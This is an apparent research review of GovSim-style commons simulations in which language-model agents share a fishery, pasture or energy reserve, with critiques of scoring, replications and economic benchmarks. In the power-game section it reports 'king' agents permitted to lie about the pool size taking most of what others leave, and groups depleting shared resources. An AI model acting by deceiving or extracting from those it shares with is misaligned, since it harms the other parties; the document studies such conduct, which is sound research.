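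The order of B and E depends on the weights. E keeps the lake full and harvests three times as much as B, but gives the whole catch to one fisher. It loses only 10 points for equality, yet still comes second. If gain had a weight of 2/8 and over-usage 1/8, E would lead by 87.5 to 82.3, using the per-person limit. Both sets of weights are judgements about how much an unequal catch matters compared with a wasted one, rather than findings about the agents. Readers who see only S cannot apply their own weights.

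The printed formula also can't have produced the study's results. With three agents, at most one can take more than half the stock in a month, so over-usage under the group's limit is never above a third and its term adds at least 16.7 points. The minimum contributions from the other terms bring the lowest possible score to about 25, so two conditions can differ by at most about 76 points. But for GPT-4.1, the score with fully positive relations is 80.7 to 82.2 points higher than with fully negative ones, depending on the type of relation. The calculation must have used a lower limit, such as one person's share, or compared the amounts agents requested instead of what they caught.

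Differences of that size are possible only if nearly every run collapsed early under negative relations and nearly every run survived under positive ones. The intervals make these differences look more precisely measured than they are. For agents with positive or negative attitudes, the difference is 81.4 points, with a 95% interval from 80.8 to 82.2. This interval comes from repeatedly resampling the five runs in each condition. If the five runs are nearly identical, every resample has nearly the same average, and the interval is narrow however few runs there are.

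When outcomes are mixed, a single run can change the score substantially. With five runs, replacing one A with one D lowers S by 16.7 points under the per-person limit. Qwen-3-32B's groups score 21.1 points lower when all agents influence one another positively than when all do so negatively (interval −52.3 to +15.8), a difference that little more than one collapsed run could explain.

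## Replications and altered versions of GovSim

Three teams have rerun GovSim, and other researchers have changed its rules. In the reruns, the weakest 2024 models fail again, but newer models succeed without being especially large. Adding one sentence that states how much each agent can sustainably take turns many failures into full survival, so long survival is weak evidence of a moral or cooperative disposition. The altered versions are hard to compare with the original because most also change what the scores measure.

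### A warning about what happens if everyone does it

Piatti and colleagues thought that models fail to think through how their harvests affect the group. To test this, they added a note to each agent's memory warning that if everyone takes more than a stated amount, the resource will shrink next month. The amount is one agent's share of the sustainable harvest limit, or 10 tons when the lake is full. The note draws on universalization, an idea from moral philosophy in which a person asks, before acting, what would happen if everybody did the same.

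With the note, groups survived about four months longer on average, each agent gained 29 more units, and efficiency rose by 24 points. These averages leave out Claude-3 Opus, which was too expensive to run again, and two combinations of model and story that already had the maximum survival time.

Curvo and colleagues repeated the test in the fishery and also found large improvements:

| Model | Months survived without the note | Months survived with it | Tons per agent with it |
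|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 115.9 |

The paper's text says that Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the note, which contradicts these figures. GPT-4o's survival time could not improve, but its catch rose from 71.3 to 115.9 tons per agent.

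The note's effect is clearest with GPT-4o-mini. Its agents caught 120 tons each over 12 months and never exceeded their share of the limit, which is at most 10 tons a month. So they must have taken exactly 10 tons every month, the number the note gave them.

### What survival reveals about an agent's motives

The note combines a moral question with a number, so its success doesn't show which of the two helped. Silverio separated them by testing a wider set of prompts based on social and ethical reasoning. The note again improved results, but most of the gain came from the number, and prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

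The number could help because it saves the agent a calculation it would get wrong, reminds it of a limit it had overlooked, or looks like an instruction. The first explanation is unlikely for Llama-3-70B, which could do this arithmetic in the original reasoning tests but rarely used it to choose a catch.

None of these explanations requires the agents to care more about each other, because even a selfish fisher does better if the lake lasts. Agents in a group that fails without the note might have held back if they had known or remembered the limit. The agents do show some willingness to comply, because nothing in the simulation forces them to stay within the limit. A better test of disposition would tell agents the limit and then put them in a situation where exceeding it benefits them, such as a month they know is the last.

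Agents can sustain the fishery without understanding moral questions or having anything like a concern for the village. *Kant-Q* (2026) rebuilds the fishery for simple learning programs that use no language and store the estimated value of each possible catch in a table. Its method builds in universalization by learning a single action for all the agents, so it selects the catch that works best when everyone takes it. Every agent catches 120 tons over 12 months. With another approach in the study, the lake also lasts all 12 months and agents average 113 tons, but they divide the catch unevenly (equality is 0.70) and overuse the lake in 16% of their monthly decisions.

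Newer language models seem to depend less on being told the limit. Van Erven and colleagues compared universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction and tried a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own position. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. Newer models could simply be better at inferring the limits, even if their values haven't changed.

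### Running the original fishery again

Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time, so they tested only the fishery. They kept the original settings and ran eight of the original models three times each. Each model repeated its original outcome, either sustaining the lake or failing. GPT-4o's agents caught 71.3 tons each, almost exactly the original 71.4. Such close agreement is to be expected with the same models, the same prompts and very little randomness. It confirms that the published code gives the published results, but is weaker evidence on whether they would hold if the prompts were worded differently.

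The team also tested newer models. DeepSeek-V3, a large model with downloadable weights, sustained the lake in every run. Its agents caught 119.4 tons each, with an efficiency of 99.5% and no over-usage. GPT-4o-mini's agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake. Twenty tons is an equal share of all the fish, so these agents may have divided the whole stock instead of the harvest that regrowth can replace.

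Some of the other figures appear inconsistent. Llama-2-7B's groups reportedly survived one month and gained 30 tons per agent, but a full lake holds only 100 tons, or 20 for each of the five fishers. The figures for four other models have the same problem. The ranking of the weaker models by gain or efficiency is therefore unreliable, although their early collapse is not in doubt.

Curvo and colleagues conclude that their results support the original claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource. Van Erven and colleagues also largely reproduced the original findings on model size, but models trained to reason did better than ordinary models of similar size, though they used more computation. Silverio's results contradict the claim, because the resource was sustained by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The original pattern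 held for the models available in 2024, but size was not the only factor.

### One careless model among careful ones

In the original benchmark, all five agents ran on the same model. Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini with stronger models to see which would influence the other.

| Group | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Tons per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | all | 12.0 | 95.9 |
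| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | one in three | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | none | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | none | 3.7 | 32.3 |

In a published conversation from a group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons of fish and the others 10 each. The others proposed a limit of 10 tons per agent, and the GPT-4o-mini agent kept to it the next month. The researchers take such changes in behavior as evidence that stronger models can guide weaker ones, but the fish stock still collapsed in the groups with GPT-4-turbo.

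The agreed limit may be part of the reason. After a first catch of 60 tons, the lake recovers only to 80, so each fisher's sustainable share is 8 tons and a limit of 10 is too high. If all five kept to 10 tons, the lake would start month 3 at 60 tons and month 4 at 20, and they would empty it that month with an average total catch of 36 tons per agent. The GPT-4-turbo groups had similar results, lasting 3.7 months and catching 32.3 tons per agent, with 69% over-usage. Four GPT-4-turbo agents could produce this result by keeping to the 10 tons that had worked when all five were careful. The DeepSeek-V3 groups survived because they cut their catch further when the lake was low.

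A group that keeps every promise can still deplete the lake's fish if it doesn't recalculate after a mistake. Survival time doesn't distinguish this failure from one caused by broken promises.

### Japanese instructions and a house full of trash

Curvo and colleagues chose Japanese to test whether a language associated with a more collectivist culture would lead to more cooperation. They translated the fishery instructions with DeepL, and a non-native Japanese speaker checked part of the translation. DeepSeek-V3 again survived 12 months and GPT-4o-mini again survived one, so the researchers report no significant difference.

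The survival results support that conclusion better than the harvest results do. DeepSeek-V3's catch fell from 119.4 tons per agent to 85.8, while GPT-4o's rose from 71.3 to 87.4. The study reports no measure of spread for the Japanese results, so both differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o's survival time is also doubtful. The study reports 11 months with no over-usage, but the stock cannot shrink if no agent ever exceeds its share of the limit, so the lake cannot have collapsed. A figure caption in the same study gives 12 months.

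In another version, agents remove trash instead of catching fish. Five agents share a house where trash piles up, and each must spend time and resources to remove it. The run ends in failure if the trash reaches 100 units. Most models that had depleted the lake's fish kept the trash below this limit. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B and both Llama-3 models survived all 12 months in every run. In some conversations, the agents proposed taking turns at the extra work, which they had not done in the fishery.

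The researchers suggest loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents tend to name large numbers, which would empty the lake in one version and clean the house in the other with no change in their attitude to the group. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a trash version in which removing too much does harm.

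The scores can't be compared between the versions either. The trash version replaces total gain with total loss, where lower is better, and inverts efficiency. Qwen2.5-7B has a loss of 10.0 and an efficiency of 100%, while DeepSeek-V3 has a loss of zero and an efficiency of 92.3%.

### A boss or a king

Borah changed who holds power, using a design based on a 2011 laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker in which one of four people could act after seeing what the others had done. In Borah's version, language-model agents share a renewable pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds and cannot talk to each other.

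In the equal-power game, all four agents choose at once, and each may take up to $30. In the boss game, three workers choose first and a boss then takes up to $30. In the king game, three peasants choose first and the king may take everything they leave. In the last game, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may lie about it.

Unlike in GovSim, agents in this simulation earn points each round for the money left in the pool. An agent that takes an extra $3 gains one point from the harvest, but each of the four agents, including the taker, loses 0.75 points from its share of what remains, so the taker's net gain that round is 0.25 points. The prompt also states the payoff formula and the number of rounds left. Under these rules, GPT-4o-mini kept the pool going for 12 rounds in every equal-power run, although it had emptied GovSim's lake in the first month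 of every run. A survival rate from one simulation therefore can't be substituted for a survival rate from the other.

Borah added a measure called the leader extraction rate, which is the share of the money left by the others that the boss or king takes, averaged over the rounds. If zₜ is the leader's harvest in round t and Qₜ is the amount the three subordinates leave, then over m rounds

$$\text{LER} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{z_t}{Q_t}$$

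The table gives the survival rate over five runs, with the leader extraction rate in brackets.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% (12%) | 100% (30%) | 60% (48%) |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% (37%) | 0% (38%) | 0% (59%) |
| o3 | 100% | 40% (18%) | 40% (42%) | 20% (21%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% (36%) | 0% (40%) | 0% (87%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% (49%) | 0% (96%) | 0% (96%) |
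| o4-mini | 40% | 0% (36%) | 0% (90%) | 0% (80%) |

Across the study's eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. Models whose leaders took a larger share tended to exhaust the pool sooner (a correlation of −0.86), partly because the game ends when a king takes everything.

The rate alone doesn't show whether a leader's harvest is sustainable. If three peasants take $15 each from a full pool and the king then takes $15, the king's rate is 20% and the pool recovers fully. If the peasants take $30 each and the king still takes $15, his rate is 50% and the pool recovers only to $30. GPT-5's bosses and kings had almost the same average rate, but its groups survived all of the boss games and none of the king games.

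An average harvest rate can also hide who took the pool below the collapse threshold of $12. The published totals for Llama-3.3-70B's king games fit only one sequence of group harvests. In round 1, the peasants took $45 between them, and the king created the shortage by taking $60 of the remaining $75, a rate of 80%. The last $15 doubled to $30. In round 2, the peasants took the pool below the threshold by harvesting $27, and the king took none of the remaining $3. The king's rates of 80% and 0% average to the reported 40%.

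Greed alone doesn't explain why some kings take everything at once, because they could earn more by taking less. Suppose the peasants take $15 each. A king who takes the remaining $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 20 points, 5 from the harvest and 15 from the money left in the pool, and could earn 240 points over 12 rounds. The models can apparently identify the better strategy. When Borah asked six of them to choose between taking the most now and a sustainable strategy that earned more over time, they answered correctly in 92% to 96% of cases. In another test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable harvest in every question, yet its kings took 96% of what the peasants left.

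In the original benchmark, models that did better on reasoning questions sustained the resource for longer. That relationship was weak in the games with a boss or king. Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour, rather than a failure of reasoning, caused the collapses. The test scores are evidence that these models had the relevant knowledge, but not that their kings used it.

### Agents that cannot exchange messages

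Removing the group chat had mixed effects on survival in the original experiments. *Theory of Scene* also removes the chat and tests whether a different way of prompting can replace it. All five agents run on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and differ only in their labels, A0 to A4. The study runs 50 games per story with each of seven prompting methods.

In the basic method, an agent reasons about what it sees and then acts. With "theory of mind" prompting, it predicts what the others will do and chooses its best response. A third method adds a check that rejects any choice based on an arbitrary convention. With the researchers' own method, the agent first works out whether the others are competing for the same resource, then divides the resource and takes the part that matches its label. The table gives average survival as a percentage of 12 rounds, followed by the group's total harvest in units.

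| Method | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reasoning | 46.5%, 226 | 21.3%, 129 | 11.7%, 109 |
| Theory of mind | 63.3%, 357 | 19.5%, 144 | 13.7%, 122 |
| Check for arbitrary conventions | 84.2%, 525 | 49.7%, 257 | 43.7%, 244 |
| Theory of scene | 99.0%, 550 | 72.0%, 254 | 84.5%, 397 |

On GovSim's metrics, fishery groups using the basic method survived an average of 5.6 rounds and caught about 45 tons per agent, an efficiency of 38%. The lowest possible survival is one round out of 12, or 8.3%.

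The same model ranges from near failure to near success on the river, depending on how the prompt organises its reasoning. The study's explanation for the weakness of theory of mind is that an agent has a reason to harvest first if it expects the others to harvest. This resembles the fear motive in the formal test for a social dilemma.

When the researchers removed the step that identifies competition for the resource, average survival across the three stories fell from 85.2% to 58.1%. According to the study, the agents without this step divided up the pool's full capacity instead of a sustainable harvest. For five agents and a full lake, that would be 20 tons each, the same amount that each of GPT-4o-mini's agents caught when they emptied their lake.

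The main results don't include over-usage or equality, and survival and total harvest alone leave some of the results unexplained. In the pasture, the resource lasted about six rounds with the check for arbitrary conventions and nearly nine with theory of scene, although the total harvest was almost the same. Over-usage could help show whether the longer-lived groups harvested more cautiously or lived with a depleted pasture. Equality matters because agents that take different roles according to their labels could sustain the resource while dividing it very unevenly.

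*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adds a round of discussion before the first harvest in its adapted fishery. A group that empties the lake at the first harvest has therefore had a chance to coordinate, which it would not have had in GovSim.

### Norms when agents don't know the payoffs

Gupta and colleagues object that the instructions in GovSim and similar benchmarks explain how harvests turn into rewards, so a model may repeat a strategy from its training data instead of working one out. Their simulation gives agents no payoff formula, so the agents must learn from their own results and from what happens to others.

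Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its harvest is that effort multiplied by the current stock and a fixed productivity. Unchanged effort therefore brings in fewer fish as the stock falls, whereas a GovSim agent that keeps asking for 10 tons takes a growing share of a shrinking lake. Regrowth differs too. If R⁺ is the stock after the harvest, K the maximum stock and r the growth rate, the next stock is

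$$R_{t+1} = R^+ + rR^+\left(1 - \frac{R^+}{K}\right)$$

Regrowth is largest when the remaining stock is half the maximum and shrinks towards zero as the stock approaches either zero or the maximum.

After harvesting, agents can pay to punish others, and they see how some of their peers have done. Each agent then proposes a rule in ordinary language, and the group votes for one. The winning rule goes into every agent's instructions for the next round. Voting takes two requests to the model per agent per round, far fewer than a long conversation would, which makes it practical to simulate larger groups.

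The experiments cross the agents' starting strategies (altruistic or selfish) with the environment (rich or scarce). The researchers therefore set the agents' disposition instead of inferring it from survival. If altruistic agents sustain the resource in a rich environment but lose it in a scarce one, the environment accounts for the difference. The researchers report systematic differences between language models in how well they sustain cooperation and form norms. They also find that punishment and learning from others can produce cooperative behaviour across models.

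Their survival time differs from GovSim's in what it measures, as well as in how it counts the last month. Each agent must consume a fixed amount every round, and the researchers remove any agent that runs out of savings. A run counts as collapsed as soon as one agent is removed, even if the stock is healthy. A low survival time can therefore result from depletion, from fishing too little, or from spending too much on punishment.

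### Scores for newer models

DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, has the strongest recent result with a full set of scores under the original fishery rules. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, the fishery lasted 12 months in every run, with 119.4 tons per agent, 99.5% efficiency, an equality score of 99.7 and no over-usage. The other two replications include DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it.

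Many results for later models come from altered versions of GovSim. GPT-5's scores are from Borah's games, which have different payoffs and no conversation. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tests GPT-4.1 with prompts that describe how the agents relate to one another. Rehm tests models that can write their own laws. Scores in these settings don't show how a model would do in GovSim itself.

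DeepSeek-V3 scored so high in the fishery that a newer model could do almost no better. Its score may also be a poor guide to performance in the other two scenarios, which Curvo and colleagues did not test. GPT-4-turbo had perfect scores in their fishery runs, but in the original experiments its pasture collapsed in all five runs.

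## Economic benchmarks: when depletion counts as a cooperation failure

The scores in GovSim and its successors compare groups with one another or with a fixed reference harvest. They do not show whether self-interested agents had any reason to conserve the resource. Economists address that question by calculating two benchmarks. The social-planner benchmark is the outcome when one decision maker maximises the whole group's benefit over time. The open-access benchmark is the outcome when each user maximises its own benefit and ignores the harm to others.

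Depletion is the classic cooperation failure when the planner would have kept the resource but self-interested users would not. If the planner would also have used it up, the loss is not a cooperation failure. If even self-interested users would have kept it, a mistake, missing information or mistrust probably caused the loss.

### The largest lasting harvest

Most economic models of fisheries use logistic regrowth, as Gupta and colleagues' simulation does. If X is the stock, K the most the environment can hold and r the growth rate of a very small stock, regrowth per period is

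$$G(X) = rX\left(1 - \frac{X}{K}\right)$$

Fish stocks regrow slowly when the lake is nearly empty, because few fish are left to breed, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room for more. Regrowth peaks when the stock is at half the lake's capacity, K/2. This peak, called the maximum sustainable yield, equals rK/4, where r is the growth rate. With a capacity of 100 tons and r = 1, it is 25 tons a year at a stock of 50 tons. At a stock of 20 tons, regrowth is 16 tons a year, so fishers could take that much indefinitely even though the stock is badly depleted.

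The figure of one half comes from the formula. According to *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers*, the stock that supports the maximum yield is typically 20 to 50 per cent of the unfished stock. Growth under GovSim's doubling rule also peaks at half of the lake's 100-ton capacity. The stock grows by 50 tons when 50 tons are left in the lake, by 30 tons when 30 are left, and by 20 tons when 80 are left.

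### Open access and the sole owner

Scott Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) traced overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing. In his model, the catch is cEP, where E is fishing effort, P is the fish population and c measures how effective the effort is. Each unit of effort costs q. More boats join as long as the catch is worth more than it costs. If a ton of fish sells for one unit of money, they stop joining when cEP = qE. By then the population has fallen to q/c and nobody earns a surplus.

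Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, show that Gordon's own model contained little biology. The biologist Milner Schaefer connected it to logistic growth three years later. An invented example shows how the combined model works. Take the lake above, with q/c equal to 20 tons:

| | Stock (tons) | Yearly catch (tons) | Cost | Surplus |
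|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Largest lasting catch | 50 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Largest lasting surplus | 60 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

An owner who wants the largest lasting surplus leaves more fish in the water than the maximum sustainable yield requires, because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. Under open access, fishers reduce the stock to a low level but do not wipe it out, since the last fish cost more to catch than they are worth. Harvesting is free in GovSim (q = 0), so it lacks the rising cost that stops fishers in Gordon's argument before the lake is empty.

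Ownership alone does not prevent this. In a 1955 reply to Gordon, Anthony Scott argued that a sole owner who cares only about the current season gets the same outcome as a common-property fishery. The outcomes differ only when the owner considers how this season's catch affects later ones. This summary of Scott's reply comes from *Tribute to Anthony Scott on the Fiftieth Anniversary* (2005), by NAAFE, an association of fisheries economists.

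Even a far-sighted owner may choose to exhaust a resource that grows slowly. If a fish stock grows in value by 3 per cent a year and the bank pays 5 per cent, the owner earns more by selling all the fish and banking the money. The mathematician Colin Clark, who worked on this problem, showed that slow-growing species are especially vulnerable to extinction. However, Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when benefits do not rise in proportion to the harvest, extinction is optimal only if the stock is small to begin with. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, showed that one well-known argument for optimal extinction relied on assumptions about harvesting that contradicted Gordon's. Under Gordon's assumption, even a very slow-growing species should survive.

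The number of users matters too. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016) models a very large population in which each person has a negligible effect on the stock. Each person wants only a certain amount of the resource, because harvesting more is not worth the effort. If these amounts add up to less than the maximum sustainable yield, an unmanaged resource survives, and people harvest it at the rate a planner would choose. If they add up to more, people exhaust the resource in finite time, even though preserving it is in their collective interest. For example, if the maximum sustainable yield is 25 tons and each person wants 0.2 tons, the resource survives with 120 users, who want 24 tons in total, but not with 130, who want 26 tons.

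In that model, the users' impatience does not affect the outcome as long as their discount rate is lower than the growth rate of a small stock. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that myopia should not be used to explain overuse in such cases. Even a patient user has no reason to hold back if their own restraint has no visible effect.

### When fisheries scientists call a stock collapsed

Fisheries scientists usually define collapse by comparing a stock with its unfished size. *Addressing the dichotomy of fishing and climate in fishery management* sets the threshold at 10 per cent of unfished biomass (the total weight of the fish) and cites other work that sets it at 20 per cent or between 10 and 20 per cent. One group it cites instead counts a collapse when landings fall below a tenth of the average of the five highest on record. Regulators also set such thresholds. Fisheries New Zealand's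 *How we assess fish stocks* describes a "hard limit", the biomass below which officials deem a stock collapsed.

A stock can count as unsustainable well before it collapses. *Assessing the sustainability of reef and demersal fish stocks in Northwest México* lists three approaches that compare a stock with the level that gives the maximum yield. The strictest treats any stock below that level as unsustainable. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization allows a stock to fall to 80 per cent of that level, and American and New Zealand authorities allow it to fall to 50 per cent.

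GovSim's threshold is 5 per cent of capacity, or a tenth of the level that gives the maximum yield. A lake with 8 tons in it therefore survives in GovSim, though it has collapsed by most of these definitions. The lake in history B of the calculated examples, which falls to 10 tons after every catch, also survives. But collapse has harsher consequences in GovSim, where a collapsed lake never recovers, whereas the climate study calculates how many years a collapsed stock needs to recover if fishing stops.

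### One owner and five selfish fishers

Suppose that one owner controls the GovSim lake and values a ton caught next month at γ times a ton caught now. The number γ is the owner's discount factor: at 1 the owner is perfectly patient, and at 0 only the present counts. As long as fewer than 50 tons would remain, each ton left in the water becomes two. Leaving it is therefore worth 2γ tons, and the owner conserves if

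$$2\gamma > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An owner would empty the lake only if they valued next month's fish at about half as much as today's or less, preferring one ton now to almost two in a month. Clark's case, in which depletion is the owner's best choice, therefore hardly arises in GovSim.

If the owner knows that month 12 is the last, the best plan is history F of the calculated examples, which empties the lake in that month and yields 650 tons in total. A group that cooperates perfectly would do the same, so the social-planner benchmark predicts an empty lake when the end is known.

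Five selfish fishers who also know which month is the last, and who expect one another to reason the same way, would empty the lake in month 1. In month 12, each asks for everything, and the random allocation gives each a fifth on average. In month 11, a fisher who leaves a ton in the water can expect a fifth of the two tons it becomes, or 0.4 tons, while taking it brings a full ton. So all five ask for everything in month 11 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. They get about 20 tons each, when a planner could have given them 130 each.

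For N fishers and a stock that multiplies by g, leaving a ton pays only if

$$\frac{g\gamma}{N} > 1$$

With g = 2, a sole owner can meet this condition, two perfectly patient fishers would break even, and a group of three or more can never meet it.

This unravelling needs a known last month, which the prompts of Piatti and colleagues do not give. Agents that know only that they will fish for many months have no final month to reason back from, and selfish fishers can then sustain the lake by threat. Suppose that each takes 10 tons a month as long as everyone else does, and that after any breach all of them ask for everything. A fisher who keeps to the plan earns 10/(1 − γ) tons in present value. One who breaks it can take the 60 tons that the others leave, and gets nothing afterwards. Keeping to the plan is at least as good if

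$$\frac{10}{1-\gamma} \geq 60, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma \geq \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The discount factor can represent the chance that the game continues as well as patience. A perfectly patient fisher who believes the run has a one-in-six chance of ending each month, and so expects it to last six months on average, is exactly at the borderline.

Immediate depletion remains an equilibrium even in the open-ended game. If the other four each ask for all 100 tons, a fisher can't preserve any of the stock by asking for less. Collapse in the first month, which counts as one month of survival, can therefore come from agents that misunderstand the lake or from selfish agents that understand it well and expect the others to take everything.

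In the original fishery runs, Llama-2-70B's agents always took exactly 20 tons each, which, like GPT-4o-mini's first catch, looks more like a fair division of the whole stock than a rush. A selfish agent that expected a rush would have asked for more, because with the others limited to 20 tons, a larger request could only have increased its catch. A more direct test would give one agent the lake to itself, as Perolat and colleagues did with a single apple-picker. If an agent without rivals still empties the lake, lack of cooperation cannot be the reason.

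Borah's money-pool game shows how much the payoffs matter to this argument. Its agents know how many rounds are left, so selfish ones could reason backwards from the last round. In the equal-power version, an agent that takes an extra $3 in the last round gains a quarter of a point. In any earlier round, if the pool still has room to double, those $3 would become $6 if left there. The agent's quarter of that, $1.50, is worth half a point, so taking the $3 early loses it a quarter of a point. Selfish agents that expect equal shares should therefore keep the pool healthy until the final round and then empty it, which would explain the 920 points of Llama-3.3-70B's groups. Both full survival and a sudden collapse at the end are compatible with pure self-interest in this game.

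### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares language models directly with both benchmarks. Four copies of one model act as prosumers, electricity users that also generate power. Each has a private battery, produces a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it can switch off. That leaves each 2.75 kWh short and the group 11 kWh short.

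The agents share a reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. A round has two halves:

- By day, the reserve regrows by the logistic formula. Each agent divides its surplus between its own battery and the reserve, which loses 5 per cent of anything contributed.
- At night, each agent decides how much demand to switch off, drains its battery and asks the reserve for more. If the requests exceed the reserve, each agent gets the same fraction of what it asked for, and expensive power from the grid ("fallback") covers the rest.

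Heavy use and deep discharge also wear down the reserve's capacity.

The agents cannot communicate or see what the others did. The prompt tells each agent to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasts, but not that the run lasts 24 rounds. It also explains that heavy use of the reserve lowers its future capacity for everyone, but does not ask the agents to preserve the reserve or cooperate.

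To vary scarcity, the researchers kept the 11 kWh shortfall fixed and changed the regrowth rate. Peak regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round, which puts demand at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak. This ratio works like Dasgupta and colleagues' threshold, in that everyone can have what they want indefinitely when it is below 1. Even at 1.2 the scarcity is mild, unlike in simulations where not everyone can survive. At that ratio, the group must switch off about 2 kWh a round to hold the reserve at its most productive level, which is about 0.5 kWh out of each agent's 3.

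The main measure is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level at which regrowth is greatest:

$$R_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\max(0,\ S_{\text{MSY},t} - S_t)}{S_{\text{MSY},t}}$$

Here Sₜ is the reserve at the end of night t, and S_MSY is half of the current capacity. The gap is 0.25 for a reserve that stays at or above S_MSY for 12 rounds and at half that level for the other 12. It is also 0.25 for a reserve that is empty for 6 of the 24 rounds and at or above S_MSY for the rest. Unlike survival time, the gap can reflect a resource running low before it fails. But S_MSY falls as capacity wears out, so the researchers also report capacity loss.

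The table gives the average gap over ten runs per cell, with the two benchmarks below.

| Demand relative to peak regrowth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Open access, γ = 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Open access, γ = 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
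| Social planner, γ = 0.90 or 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At 1.2, 29 of the 30 groups nearly emptied the reserve, on average in round 14 for Grok and round 20 for GPT. The controls at 0.8 and 1.0 show that the prompt does not make the models drain a reserve regardless of conditions. The planner's zero gap shows that depletion was avoidable.

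Depletion also raised the agents' own costs, even within the 24 rounds. The benchmarks set the cost of a kWh of fallback at 1 unit and a kWh switched off at half a unit. Holding the reserve steady at 1.2 would have cost a group about 24 units. Grok's groups needed 264 kWh beyond their daily surplus. Their batteries began with 10 kWh and the reserve with 30 kWh, and regrowth could have added at most 131 kWh before the reserve ran out. This left at least 93 kWh that the batteries and reserve could not cover. Fallback supplied only 28 kWh of it, so the agents must have switched off the rest. Their cost was therefore at least 60 units, more than twice the cost of holding the reserve steady. The researchers' list of physical burdens covers fallback, deep discharge and lost capacity but leaves out demand that agents switched off, so it understates how much service these groups lost.

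### Were the agents impatient?

In the open-access calculation, self-interested agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 keep the reserve, but at 0.90 they deplete it about as much as the models did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like "impatient optimisers". This describes how the reserve changed over time, and they do not claim to have measured a discount factor inside the models. They note that limited planning, a partial grasp of regrowth or failed coordination could produce the same pattern.

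The description has some support, since for each model a single range of discount factors fits both scarcity levels: 0.91 to 0.92 for GPT, 0.90 to 0.91 for Gemini and about 0.90 for Grok. However, it fails in a further condition, where the researchers raised the regrowth rate to 0.90 and demand to 16.2 kWh, keeping the ratio at 1.2. Faster regrowth brings the benefits of restraint sooner, so the open-access gap at γ = 0.90 drops to 0.193, but the models' gaps rose to 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok.

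A rule without foresight fits Grok better. Under this rule, each agent stores its whole surplus in its own battery, requests everything else it needs from the reserve, and switches nothing off until the reserve is empty. The second row shows the results of applying the published equations to this rule. For the fast-regrowth condition, the calculation assumes that the batteries start with the same charge as in the other conditions.

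| Reserve gap | Demand at 1.1 | Demand at 1.2 | 1.2 with fast regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Ask for everything needed | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Open access, γ = 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

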